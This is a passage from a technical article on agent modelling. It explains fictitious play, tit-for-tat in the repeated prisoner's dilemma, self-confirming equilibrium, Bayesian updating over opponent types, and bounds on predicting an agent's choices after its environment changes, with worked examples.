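# Modelling another agent: how predictions are built from its behaviour, and how its behaviour comes to depend on them

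## What a model of another agent is

Agent modelling is the study of how one decision-maker can predict another by observing its behaviour. The decision-makers may be people, firms or computer programs. A negotiator guesses what price the other side will accept, a driver at a junction judges whether the oncoming car will slow down, and a poker program estimates how often a particular player bluffs. The problem is about as old as game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Researchers in artificial intelligence later took it up for chess, dialogue systems and robot football. Many still call it opponent modelling, even when the two sides want the same thing, because so much of the early work concerned competitive games.

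An agent is anything that observes its situation and chooses among actions, such as showing heads or accepting an offer. The agent that keeps the model is A, or the modeller, and the agent whose behaviour A predicts is B, or the modelled agent.

A bases its predictions about B on the history, which is everything A has observed of the interaction so far. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey by Albrecht and Stone (2018), writes the history as a sequence $H = \langle o^1, o^2, \dots, o^t \rangle$, where each $o$ is what A observed at one step. In a simple game, each entry might be the pair of moves that the players made in one round. Often A sees less than that. A poker player does not see the other's cards, and a football robot has to infer a pass from the way the ball and the players moved. B may therefore act on information that is not in A's history.

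B's policy is the rule by which it acts. It gives the probability of each action after each possible history, which Albrecht and Stone write as $P(a \mid H)$. If the rule always puts probability 1 on a single action, B is deterministic. Otherwise it is stochastic, either because it randomises on purpose or because it makes mistakes, as people do. Game theorists usually say "strategy" where computer scientists say "policy". Many textbook definitions are a little narrower. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, define a policy as a mapping from the current state of the environment to probabilities of actions. That is enough when the current state contains everything that matters for the choice. An agent that still responds to something that happened twenty rounds ago needs the history-based definition, unless the state includes a record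 of that event.

In Albrecht and Stone's general definition, a model is a function that takes some portion of the observed history and returns a prediction of some property of the modelled agent. The property may be B's next action, its goal, its current plan, or its broad class of behaviour, such as "aggressive" or "defensive". The prediction is normally a probability for each possibility, so a model of a coin-player might return heads 0.7 and tails 0.3.

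The definition doesn't specify how the function works. It can be a table of how often B has done each thing, or a small machine with a few internal states whose transitions A adjusts as it watches B. In most recent work, according to *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025), it is a neural network with a component trained specifically to represent properties of the other agents. In every case, A's model of B's policy is distinct from the policy itself, and the two can differ. In the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) write $\pi_j$ for the policy of agent $j$ and $\hat{\pi}_j$ for a model of agent $j$.

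Every such model relies on some regularity in B. Maisonhaute and colleagues point out that nothing can be learnt from past experience in a completely chaotic environment. Researchers therefore often assume that B's behaviour is fixed, in the sense that B follows one unchanging rule, even if its actions vary with its circumstances. For example, an agent that answers an insult with an insult may follow the same rule in all company but act differently when its company changes. An agent that learns is harder to model, particularly if it builds a model of A and acts on it.

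### Two games

Two small games are enough to show most of what can happen between A and B.

In matching pennies, each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails, and both reveal their coins at once. A wins 1 from B if the coins match, and B wins 1 from A if they differ. So A wants to predict B, and B wants to be unpredictable.

The prisoner's dilemma mixes conflict with a common interest. In the story that gave the game its name, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each of them leniency for confessing. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. In the standard vocabulary, staying silent is cooperating and confessing is defecting. With the usual numbers, the payoffs are these:

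| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If the game is played only once, A has no use for a model of B, because A should defect whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating.

Things are different when the same two players meet repeatedly and remember what happened, because each can then reward or punish the other for earlier moves. The best-known policy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did in the round before. It is a fixed policy because its rule never changes, but its actions vary with the other player's, and it needs to look back only one round.

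The political scientist Robert Axelrod made tit-for-tat famous in the early 1980s, when he invited game theorists to submit programs for the repeated game and ran them against one another. Tit-for-tat won, and won again in a second tournament with 63 entrants who had all seen the results of the first. Its reputation has slipped since. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a set of anniversary tournaments held in 2004 and 2005. Tit-for-tat finished fourteenth of fifty in the one closest to Axelrod's design. How well a policy does depends heavily on which other policies it meets.

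One of the two top programs in that later tournament, Adaptive Pavlov, was a modeller in the sense defined above. Its designer, Li, guessed in advance which policies other people would enter. The program played tit-for-tat for six rounds, used the opponent's replies to classify it as one of those policies, and then switched to a policy that did well against that one. Its model took six rounds of history as input and produced a class of behaviour as output, which the program used to pick a prepared response.

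Tit-for-tat never defects first, so every opponent that also never defects first cooperates for all six rounds and leaves the same history. Adaptive Pavlov therefore could not tell an opponent that would have punished a defection from one that would have kept cooperating regardless, and it missed the chance to exploit the second kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it won only because Li had correctly guessed that few unconditional cooperators would enter.

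### Best response and equilibrium

To choose an action, A needs its own payoffs as well as a prediction. A best response is the action or policy with the highest expected payoff, given the prediction.

Matching pennies is a simple example of the calculation. Suppose A predicts that B will show heads with probability $q$. If A shows heads, it wins 1 with probability $q$ and loses 1 with probability $1-q$, so its average payoff is $2q - 1$. If A shows tails, its average payoff is $1 - 2q$. Heads is therefore the best response when $q$ is above one half, and tails is the best response when $q$ is below one half. If B shows heads 60% of the time, A earns an average of 0.2 per round by always showing heads. When $q$ is exactly one half, both choices are equally good, which is why textbooks speak of a set of best responses.

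An equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, each of which is a best response to the others. In the only equilibrium of matching pennies, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. Neither can gain by changing policy, since every policy earns 0 on average against an opponent who plays this way.

A could play its half of the equilibrium without modelling B. In matching pennies that is safe, because A then averages 0 whatever B does. But A also averages 0 against a B that shows heads 60% of the time, when it could average 0.2 a round. Designers of chess programs faced the same choice, and the dominant approach was to plan against a flawless, worst-case opponent. Albrecht and Stone describe how researchers realised that real players have biases and limited powers of calculation, and that a program that accounted for these limits could do better than one that assumed perfection.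 People are also poor at imitating a fair coin because they switch sides too often, so a model can be useful even in matching pennies.

If A uses the model by always showing heads, A becomes very easy to predict. If B notices and switches to tails, A loses 1 every round.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma there is a further reason to keep a model: there are too many equilibria for A to work out by reasoning alone what B will do. Suppose that after each round there is a probability $p$ of another, and that B plays tit-for-tat. If A cooperates throughout, it gets 3 every round, for an expected total of $3/(1-p)$. Defecting throughout earns 5 once and then 1 per round. That is the worse choice for A if $p$ is above one half. A's other temptation is to alternate, defecting and then cooperating, which earns 5 and 0 by turns and comes to $5/(1-p^2)$. Steady cooperation is at least as good as that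 when

$$\frac{3}{1-p} \ge \frac{5}{1-p^2}, \quad \text{that is, when } 3(1+p) \ge 5, \text{ or } p \ge \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

If the chance of another round is at least two in three, always cooperating is a best response to tit-for-tat. Two tit-for-tat players always cooperate with each other, so they are in equilibrium.

But two players who always defect are also in equilibrium. Against an unconditional defector, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, and nothing A does will change B's behaviour. By the folk theorem, if the game is likely enough to continue, there are equilibria with any proportion of mutual cooperation from none to all. Even if A knows the rules and payoffs and is sure that B is rational, it can't tell from these whether to expect cooperation, so it has to watch how B plays.

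If both players know in advance how many rounds there will be, backward reasoning predicts that they will defect in every one. Neither can be punished after the last round, so both defect in it. Their choices in the round before therefore can't affect the last, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first. The argument is valid, but it requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, to be certain that the other is certain, and to remain so through a long run of moves that contradict it. In 1950 the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. In long games of known length, people behave much as they do in games with no fixed end, except in the final few rounds.

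### Causal effect and correlation

Whether A's prediction changes what B does, or merely agrees with it, is a causal question. The usual way to answer it is to imagine setting one variable by hand, leaving alone everything that does not depend on it, and seeing what else changes. Setting the variable is called an intervention, and the change that follows is the causal effect. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) say that an intervention on a variable alters what is causally downstream of it and leaves what is upstream as it was.

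Take two neighbours whose heating comes on automatically on cold mornings. Say that half of all mornings are cold. Anyone who hears the first boiler start can be sure that the second is running too, so the correlation is perfect. Now switch on the first boiler by hand, on a morning picked at random. The chance that the second is running is only one half, exactly as it would have been otherwise. Neither boiler acts on the other, and the cold acts on both. In the notation of causal models, where "do" marks an intervention,

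$$P(\text{second on} \mid \text{first on}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{second on} \mid do(\text{first on})) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A prediction can be related to behaviour in this way. Suppose that B, playing matching pennies, usually repeats a choice after winning and switches after losing. A spots the habit and writes a forecast in a notebook before each round. The forecasts match B's choices most of the time, because both depend on B's habit and the result of the last round. But the forecasts don't affect the choices. If somebody changed "heads" to "tails" in the notebook, B would still play the same side.

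If B reads the notebook before choosing, changing the entry changes B's choice. B wants the coins to differ, so if the page says "heads", B expects A to show heads and shows tails. MacDermott and colleagues draw the same distinction for Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which a reliable predictor has filled a box or left it empty based on its forecast of the chooser's decision. While the box is closed, the forecast and the decision agree because both depend on the chooser's predisposition. If the box is transparent, the chooser can see what the forecast was, so the forecast can influence the decision.

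The central claim of the subject is that B's behaviour shapes A's model, the model shapes what A does, and what A does can shape what B does next. A's model depends on B's behaviour almost by definition, since a model whose output never varied with that behaviour would be useless. B's behaviour comes to depend on the model only if A acts on its prediction in a way that affects B, or B finds out what A expects. If A keeps the notebook private and plays as it would have without it, the notebook has no effect on B's next coin.

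## Choosing what the model must predict

Before A can learn about B, it has to decide what its model should predict. The simplest target is B's next action. To predict it, A counts how often B has taken each action and treats the proportions as probabilities. If A then chooses a best response to those proportions, the procedure is called fictitious play, which dates from 1951. Albrecht and Stone treat it as the archetype of methods for reconstructing a policy from observed actions. It needs almost no memory and gives usable predictions after a few rounds.

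In some games A needs only the frequencies of B's moves. After a round of matching pennies, A sees both coins and can work out what it would have won by showing the other side. Fudenberg and Levine (2016), in *Whither Game Theory?*, call this passive learning. A's choice doesn't affect what it sees, so A has no reason to try an unusual move to gain information. This holds only as long as B's choice doesn't depend on A's earlier moves. If it does, A's own moves affect the frequencies it is counting.

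### Why action frequencies are not enough

Suppose A and B play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. B plays tit-for-tat, but A doesn't know this. For the first ten rounds, A alternates between cooperating (C) and defecting (D).

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | D |
| **B** | C | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | D | C |

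B has cooperated in 6 rounds of 10. A frequency model therefore gives B a 0.6 probability of cooperating in round 11, whatever A does, and A's expected payoffs are

$$\text{defect: } 0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 3.4, \qquad \text{cooperate: } 0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 0 = 1.8.$$

Defecting looks much better, so A defects from then on. B copies each defection, and A gets 1 a round instead of 3.4. A counted correctly but was wrong to treat the 0.6 as a fact about B alone, because it partly resulted from A's own alternation.

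A response model predicts how B would act after each action A might take. A can build one from the same ten rounds by sorting B's moves according to what A did in the round before. B cooperated all five times after A cooperated and defected all four times after A defected. A can then use the model to compare plans that cover many rounds. Permanent defection earns 1 a round. Continued alternation earns 0 and 5 in turn, an average of 2.5. Steady cooperation earns 0 in round 11, because B is still responding to A's last defection, and 3 in every round after that.

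The improvement depends on sorting B's moves by A's move in the previous round. Suppose A had instead sorted them by its move in the same round. B cooperated in all five rounds when A defected, and in only one of the five when A cooperated. A would then expect 5 a round from defecting and 0.6 from cooperating, which is even further from the truth than the plain count. B can't see A's move before choosing, so that move can't have caused the pattern. The pattern appears because A was alternating and B was copying A's previous move.

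B's decision factors are the parts of the history that its choice depends on. Albrecht and Stone warn that A's predictions can be very unreliable if A neither knows these factors nor can recover them from what it observes. Sorting B's past actions by everything A has observed would require too much data. If A sorts by the last $n$ observations and each can take $m$ values, it needs up to $m^n$ separate distributions. A round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so five rounds of memory require 1,024 distributions and ten rounds require more than a million, most of which A would never have the data to estimate. One method that Albrecht and Stone describe learns frequencies for several lengths of memory at once, then uses the shortest that predicts about as well as the longest.

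A also has to decide whether to treat B as deterministic. If B is deterministic and A knows the factors B's decisions depend on, one observation of each case is enough to show what B does in that case. Some programs that treat B as deterministic model it as a state machine and search for the smallest one that agrees with every observation. Tit-for-tat needs only two states. But if B slipped even once, A would need a more complicated machine to explain it. A model that allows for chance avoids this problem but needs many observations of each case.

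Finally, A must assume either that B's rule is fixed or that it can change. If the rule is fixed, an old observation is as useful as a recent one. If it can change, A must either rely mainly on recent rounds, which leaves it less data, or try to model the change.

### Types, goals and learning rules

Building a response model from scratch can take longer than the interaction lasts. A can save time by starting with a list of types, each a complete candidate policy for B, and updating their probabilities as B acts. Suppose the list contains only unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection and tit-for-tat. In the ten rounds above, B's first move rules out unconditional defection and its third rules out unconditional cooperation. Only tit-for-tat remains, so after three rounds A can predict B's move after any history. But if no type on the list resembles B, the predictions can be badly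 wrong, and A can't detect this from the probabilities, because they only compare the types with one another.

The other agent's broad class of behaviour is easier to predict, and knowing the class is enough if A, like Adaptive Pavlov, has a prepared response for each one. But the class label alone doesn't give A the probability of any particular move, so A can't use it to plan a new response.

A more ambitious model infers the goals and beliefs behind B's actions. A assumes that B chooses sensibly given what it wants and believes, and looks for the goals and beliefs that would explain its behaviour. Albrecht and Stone describe a program for games such as checkers that estimated how many moves ahead its opponent was searching and how much weight the opponent put on each feature of the position. Negotiation programs similarly infer how much the other side cares about the price of a car compared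 with its size or colour. A can then predict B's choice in a situation that has never come up by working out what would serve B's goals there.

Inferring B's goals requires assuming that B is rational, which may be false, and more observation doesn't always remove the ambiguity. Someone who walks to a closed shop may want the exercise, or may want bread and believe that the shop is open. Different goals can also call for the same actions for a long time. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cook mixing batter that could be for pancakes or muffins. A robot that only watches may not find out which until much of the work is done.

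If B's behaviour keeps changing, the rule by which B learns may be the stable thing to predict. Suppose that B uses fictitious play in matching pennies. It counts A's heads and tails, expects the side that A has shown more often, and shows the opposite. Start B's count of heads at one half and its count of tails at zero, so that the two never tie. B expects heads and shows tails. A, who knows the rule, also shows tails and wins. Now tails is ahead in B's count, so B shows heads, A does the same, and A wins again, and this continues for as long as they play. B shows each side half the time, so counting only how often B shows each side would give A no advantage. Fudenberg and Levine mention that an exact best response to past frequencies leaves a player open to a clever opponent.

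A learning rule is harder to identify than a fixed policy, because A has to see how B changes in response to different experiences and know what B observed. If B learns by keeping a model of A, then A needs to model B's model of A.

### Responses that A has never tested

The response model in the tit-for-tat example got the right answer partly by luck. In the ten rounds, A never cooperated or defected twice in a row, so to predict how B would respond to steady cooperation, A had to assume that B looks back only one round.

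B could ignore A altogether and still have produced the same ten moves as tit-for-tat, by cooperating in rounds 1 and 2 and then defecting in odd rounds and cooperating in even ones. Against this version of B, permanent defection earns 1 and 5 by turns, for an average of 3, while steady cooperation averages only 1.5. A's best plan therefore depends on which B it faces. Another hundred rounds of alternation by A wouldn't distinguish them, since both would go on producing identical moves, so A has to do something it hasn't done before.

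A may never discover that its belief is mistaken if that belief keeps it from trying the new action. Fudenberg and Levine (1993) named this situation in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others. These beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play, but may be wrong about what would happen otherwise. The players see nothing that contradicts their beliefs, so they have no reason to revise them.

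Fudenberg and Levine illustrate the idea with a stylised game between a central bank and consumers. The bank chooses high or low inflation, and consumers see the choice and respond with high or low unemployment. The bank gets 2 for low unemployment and a further 1 for low inflation. Consumers always prefer low unemployment, so low inflation would give the bank 3. But suppose the bank believes that consumers would respond to low inflation with high unemployment. It then expects only 1 from low inflation and 2 from high, so it chooses high. Consumers respond with low unemployment, as the bank expected, and the bank gets 2 every time without learning that it could have had 3. Fudenberg and Levine suggest this explains why the Federal Reserve took decades to abandon the idea that inflation could produce a lasting rise in employment. A game this simple can show that the mechanism is possible,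 but it can't establish that it was at work in the 1960s.

*Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) adds the technical qualification that, with two players and a single set of beliefs for each, any outcome of a self-confirming equilibrium can also occur in an ordinary one. Suppose the consumers really did plan to answer low inflation with high unemployment. The bank's belief would then be true, and the plan would not reduce the consumers' payoff, because they would never have to carry it out. With three players, the same outcome may not be possible in an ordinary equilibrium, because two of them may hold different false beliefs about the third. The 1993 paper included a theorem on when consistent beliefs guarantee an ordinary equilibrium outcome, but *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) disproved it with a counterexample. The qualification is little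 help to the modeller, because the bank still gets 2 when it could get 3.

A false belief that leads to action usually doesn't last as long as one that prevents it. Fudenberg and Levine (2009) illustrate this with government policy in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*. A government that wrongly expects a policy to work will adopt it, see it fail and eventually drop it, but one that wrongly expects a good policy to fail won't adopt it, and so gets no evidence about whether it works.

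Even a varied record can lack the one observation that matters. In another example from Fudenberg and Levine, an international agency sets policy for two countries, and a foreign firm has two units of capital to invest. Investment under a monopoly is worth 3 in total to the country and the firm. Under competition it is worth 4, but the firm's share falls from 2 to 1. Normally both countries grant monopolies. Occasionally one refuses to grant one, and the firm moves all its capital to the other country. The agency has seen this many times, and the country that refused always got nothing, so the agency keeps the monopolies. But it has never seen both countries refuse at once. If they did, the firm would have nowhere better to go and would still invest, because 1 is more than 0.

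The agency could have reached the right answer without a trial if it had known the firm's payoffs. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine define a stricter version of self-confirming equilibrium in which players use what they know of the others' payoffs to form beliefs about untested responses. The ability to infer such responses from payoffs is a strong reason to model goals as well as actions.

### The cost of finding out

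When A doesn't know B's goals, it can experiment to learn them, but the experiment may also change how B behaves in their later interactions.

Suppose that A and B have cooperated in every round so far and that 50 rounds remain. If A keeps cooperating, it will get 150 points. But B might be an unconditional cooperator that A could exploit. To find out, A could defect once, go back to cooperating, and then defect for the rest of the game if B doesn't retaliate. Against an unconditional cooperator, this plan earns 5, then 3, then 5 for 48 rounds, or 248 in all. Against tit-for-tat, A gets 149, one point less than if it had kept cooperating. B might also be a player that cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. In that case A gets 5 in the first round and 0 in each of the next two, by which time it knows that B won't go back to cooperating, and then 1 a round to the end,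 for a total of 52. The test could therefore gain or lose A 98 points, and A can't tell from the history so far which is more likely.

Some programs explore by occasionally choosing a move at random. Albrecht and Stone point out that this ignores the risk of influencing B in ways that A didn't intend. A can instead calculate the value of information for each possible move by working out what it might learn, how that would change its later choices, and how the move would affect B. A full calculation has to repeat this reasoning for every later round, so some methods allow for one change of belief and treat beliefs as constant after that.

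Ghose and colleagues' robot explores more gently, balancing what it can learn about a person's goal against progress on the task. For each situation that might arise, it computes how much the actions expected under different goals differ, and it steers the person towards situations where they differ a lot. In a cooking task with up to 30 possible meals, and in a game of hide-and-seek, it identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the methods it was compared with. One of those methods, which put information gain first, led the robot to take many actions that didn't suit the person's real goal. Ghose and colleagues' approach assumes that the robot starts with a list of possible goals and that the person sticks to one of them.

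The more a player values future rounds, the more worthwhile it is to explore. A player who cares only about the present round never experiments. Fudenberg and Levine report that patient players experiment enough to correct false beliefs about what follows a single departure from normal play. But false beliefs about what would happen two or more steps away can survive even among very patient players.

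### What past behaviour implies about a new situation

A can't test some situations in advance, but it might still try to predict what B will do in them from what B wants and how B has behaved elsewhere. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much can be predicted this way. They write about AI systems, but the result applies to any agent that meets their assumptions.

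They assume that B acts as if it had a causal model of its surroundings and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility under that model. The observer can see the utility that B is pursuing, and has data on the results of every available decision in the original environment. They also assume that B's model is right about the effects of each decision in that environment, a condition they call grounding. The environment then changes. In the simplest case, an outside intervention fixes a variable $Z$ at the value $z$. They ask whether the observer can rule out any of B's options after the change.

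The difficulty is that many causal models fit the original data and disagree about the new environment, and the observer doesn't know which of them B has. Take the case where the utility $Y$ is either 0 or 1 and B has no further information when it decides. Compare two decisions, $d$ and $d^*$, and let $\Delta$ be how much more utility B expects from $d$ than from $d^*$ after the change. The lowest value of $\Delta$ that is compatible with the data is

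$$\Delta_{\min} = P_d(z, Y=1) + P_{d^*}(z, Y=0) - 1.$$

Here $P_d(z, Y=1)$ is the probability, in the original environment, that $Z$ had the value $z$ and the result was good when B chose $d$. The other term is the probability that $Z$ had that value and the result was bad when B chose $d^*$. Where $Z$ already had the value $z$, the intervention changes nothing, so the data still apply. In every other case, the observer must allow for B expecting $d$ to fail and $d^*$ to succeed. If $\Delta_{\min}$ is still above zero, B will not choose $d^*$. If it isn't, $d^*$ is at least as good as $d$ under some model that fits all the data.

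Neither probability can exceed the share of cases in which $Z$ had the value $z$. The observer therefore can't rule anything out unless the new condition was already present in more than half of cases, on average across the two decisions.

In the paper's running example, B is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. A patient's blood pressure is in one of two states, and 40% of patients are in state 1. In the population the observer has data on, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. A hospital then wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug, which puts all of them in state 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both reproduce the original data exactly. In one, treatment 1 would work for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 would work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. B will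 choose treatment 1 if it has the first model and treatment 0 if it has the second.

The formula leads to the same conclusion. Treatment 1 worked for every patient in state 1, who were 0.4 of the total, and treatment 0 failed for half of them, or 0.2 of the total. The lower bound on B's preference for treatment 1 is therefore $0.4 + 0.2 - 1 = -0.4$, and the bound for treatment 0 is $-0.8$. Neither bound is above zero, so the observer can't exclude either choice, despite knowing what B wants and having perfect data on how both treatments performed.

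Weaker assumptions make the bounds looser. If B's beliefs about the original environment may be slightly inaccurate, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between distributions, the two bounds fall to $-0.55$ and $-0.88$. If B is pursuing something that only resembles the utility the observer sees, they fall again by an amount that depends on how close the resemblance is. With no known resemblance, they reach $-1$, the lowest possible value, and the data are useless. The bounds also reach $-1$ if B learns that something about $Z$ has changed but the change is not specified. Data from several environments can tighten the bounds, and so can knowledge of which variables affect which.

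These bounds are worst-case because they cover every model that fits the data, however contrived. An observer with good reason to think some models more plausible than others can predict more than the bounds allow, but that reason must come from something other than the behaviour already observed, such as knowledge of how B's designers built it.

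## Updating the model from past behaviour

Once A has decided what its model should predict, it needs a rule for revising the prediction each time B acts. The simplest rule is to count, as in fictitious play. George W. Brown, who proposed it in 1951, meant it as a method for calculating the solution of a game, but it also describes a player who learns from experience:

1. Give each of B's possible actions a starting count. This may be zero, in which case A's first move is a guess.
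2. Divide each count by the total to get the predicted probability of that action.
3. Choose the action with the highest expected payoff in the next round.
4. See what B does, add one to the count for that action, and go back to step 2.

If $n_0(b)$ is the starting count for action $b$, and B has taken that action $n_t(b)$ times in $t$ rounds, A's prediction is

$$\hat{\pi}_t(b) = \frac{n_0(b) + n_t(b)}{\sum_{b'} n_0(b') + t}.$$

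If A has no starting counts, it predicts heads with probability 0.75 after seeing heads, heads, tails, heads. If it had started with one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, it would predict 4/6, or about 0.67. Starting counts matter most in the early rounds, when A has few observations. Albrecht and Stone describe a poker program that starts from equilibrium play and shifts towards what the opponent does, so it treats a new opponent as competent until the evidence suggests otherwise.

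In fictitious play, each player makes the strong assumption that the other is, as Berger puts it, playing a stationary mixed strategy. This means that B draws every move from the same probabilities, whatever has happened before. If that is true, the order of B's moves carries no information, and A needs only the counts.

Tit-for-tat breaks the assumption, so A needs the separate counts of a response model. For each context $c$, such as a particular outcome of the last round, A estimates the probability that B will choose $b$ as $n(b,c)/n(c)$, the share of times that B chose $b$ in that context. One method in Albrecht and Stone's survey picks the contexts by keeping counts for every subset of the last few events and using whichever subset gives the most definite prediction. If a context has come up only once, B has done the same thing in it 100% of the time, so the prediction looks certain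 unless the program corrects for the small sample. When the present context is new, a program can use data from similar ones. In robot football, these might be earlier moments when the ball and the players were in nearly the same places.

A can also discount old observations. It multiplies every count by a number $\delta$ slightly below 1 before adding each new observation, so that with no starting counts the prediction becomes

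$$\hat{\pi}_t(b) = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{t} \delta^{\,t-s}\,[b_s = b]}{\sum_{s=1}^{t} \delta^{\,t-s}},$$

where $[b_s = b]$ is 1 if B chose $b$ in round $s$ and 0 otherwise. With $\delta = 0.9$, an observation from ten rounds ago has about a third of the weight of the latest one.

### Where fictitious play converges, and where it doesn't

If both players use fictitious play, each wrongly assumes that the other is stationary. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, this error does not matter in the long run. *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (Robinson, 1951) proves this for every such game with two players and a finite number of moves. Each such game has a value $v$, the average payoff that A can guarantee itself and that B can hold it to. The most A could earn per round with a single fixed reply to B's move frequencies so far is at least $v$, and the least B could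 hold A to with a single fixed reply to A's frequencies is at most $v$. Robinson showed that both amounts approach $v$ as play continues.

Her proof works up from smaller games to larger ones. She divides play into long stretches of equal length. If some move is never a best response during a stretch, the players are in effect playing a smaller game, for which the theorem already holds, so the total gap between the two numbers grows very little. If every move is a best response at some point in the stretch, the total gap at the end can't exceed a fixed limit. Either way, the total gap grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the gap per round shrinks to zero.

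The gap can shrink very slowly. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that it would shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, so that four times as many rounds would halve it. Daskalakis and Pan studied the game in which A wins 1 if both players choose the same one of $n$ options and 0 otherwise. They showed that, with some ways of breaking ties, the gap may shrink only in proportion to $t^{-1/n}$. With ten options, halving it would then take 1,024 times as many rounds.

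Fictitious play also converges in every game with two players and two moves each, but convergence of the frequencies doesn't make the predictions useful. Suppose A and B want to meet, either at a café or in a park, and can't communicate. A starts with half a count for B going to the café, and B starts with half a count for A going to the park. On the first day A goes to the café and B to the park. Each then expects the other to repeat that choice and switches, so they miss each other again. This goes on for ever, even though each correctly estimates that the other goes to each place about half the time. If either had sorted the other's moves by what happened the day before, the alternation would have been obvious within a week.

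With three moves, even the frequencies can fail to settle. Shapley (1963), in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, a memorandum that came out as a paper the following year, gave the standard counterexample. van Strien and Sparrow (2011), in *Fictitious play in 3 × 3 games*, describe it in words: A prefers to copy B, and B prefers to be one move ahead of A. Number the moves 1, 2 and 3, with 1 following 3. A gets 1 for a match, B gets 1 for being one ahead, and both get nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, each plays every move a third of the time. If both start on move 1 and keep their current move whenever there is a tie, fictitious play goes like this:

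| Rounds | A's move | Share of that move in all A's play so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 1 | 100% |
| 4–14 | 2 | 79% |
| 15–45 | 3 | 69% |
| 46–118 | 1 | 64% |
| 119–282 | 2 | 62% |

A repeats one move until B's new favourite overtakes the old one in A's counts. The total to overtake keeps growing, so each run is more than twice as long as the one before. At the end of each run, the move A has just been repeating makes up about 60% of its play so far, so the shares never approach a third. Yet A changes its move only four times in 282 rounds, so B would nearly always have been right if it had simply expected A to repeat its last move.

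People don't seem to behave quite like this. *A Simple Test of Learning Theory* reports an experiment in which fixed pairs repeatedly played one of two three-move games, one of which was predicted to be unstable under learning. In both games, average play stayed close to equilibrium whether payoffs were high or low, but the data contained strong cycles. A modeller could have used these cycles to predict moves, but would have missed them by looking only at overall frequencies.

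Predicting other players by counting their past actions can work better when old actions are forgotten. Foster and Young's *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* shows that rules of the fictitious-play type fail to converge in certain coordination games. When the players eventually forget past actions and occasionally make small random deviations, they coordinate in the long run with probability one.

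### Updating probabilities over types

If A has a list of types, it begins by giving each type $\theta$ a prior probability $P(\theta)$, its probability before B has done anything. As B plays, A multiplies the prior by the probabilities that the type gave to B's actual moves, and divides by the total for all types so that the results add up to 1:

$$P(\theta \mid H) = \frac{P(\theta)\,\prod_{s=1}^{t} P(b_s \mid H_{s-1}, \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta')\,\prod_{s=1}^{t} P(b_s \mid H_{s-1}, \theta')}.$$

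Here $H_{s-1}$ is the history before round $s$. The result is the posterior probability of the type. To predict B's next move, A averages the types' predictions, weighting each by that type's posterior probability.

Suppose type 1 plays heads with probability 0.9 and type 2 with probability 0.5, and A considers them equally likely. B plays heads, heads, tails, heads. The probability of this record is $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.0729$ under type 1 and $0.5^4 = 0.0625$ under type 2. The posterior probability of type 1 is therefore $0.0729 / (0.0729 + 0.0625) = 0.538$, and the probability that B plays heads next is $0.538 \times 0.9 + 0.462 \times 0.5 = 0.715$.

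| Record so far | Probability of type 1 | Predicted probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| H | 0.643 | 0.757 |
| H, H | 0.764 | 0.806 |
| H, H, T | 0.393 | 0.657 |
| H, H, T, H | 0.538 | 0.715 |

Each head multiplies the odds in favour of type 1 by 1.8 and each tail divides them by 5, so one tail cancels out almost three heads.

If a type gives probability zero to something B does, A permanently rules out that type. This is efficient if the types are exact, but A would be wrong to drop tit-for-tat because B once pressed the wrong button. A can avoid this by building a small chance of error into every type. A also needs to choose its prior carefully. Albrecht and Stone cite experiments in which the prior had a significant long-term effect on payoffs, even though evidence about B kept accumulating. One possible reason is that A's early moves depend on the prior and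 B may keep reacting to them.

### When B is not on the list

Suppose B really plays heads 70% of the time, which is exactly halfway between the two types, so neither is correct. If B plays 70 heads in the first 100 rounds, the odds on type 1 are $1.8^{70} \times 0.2^{30}$, or about 0.0008 to 1. A is then more than 99.9% sure that B is tossing a fair coin.

In the long run, the posterior settles on the listed type with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from B's real policy. For a coin that really shows heads with probability $p$ and a type that predicts $q$, this is

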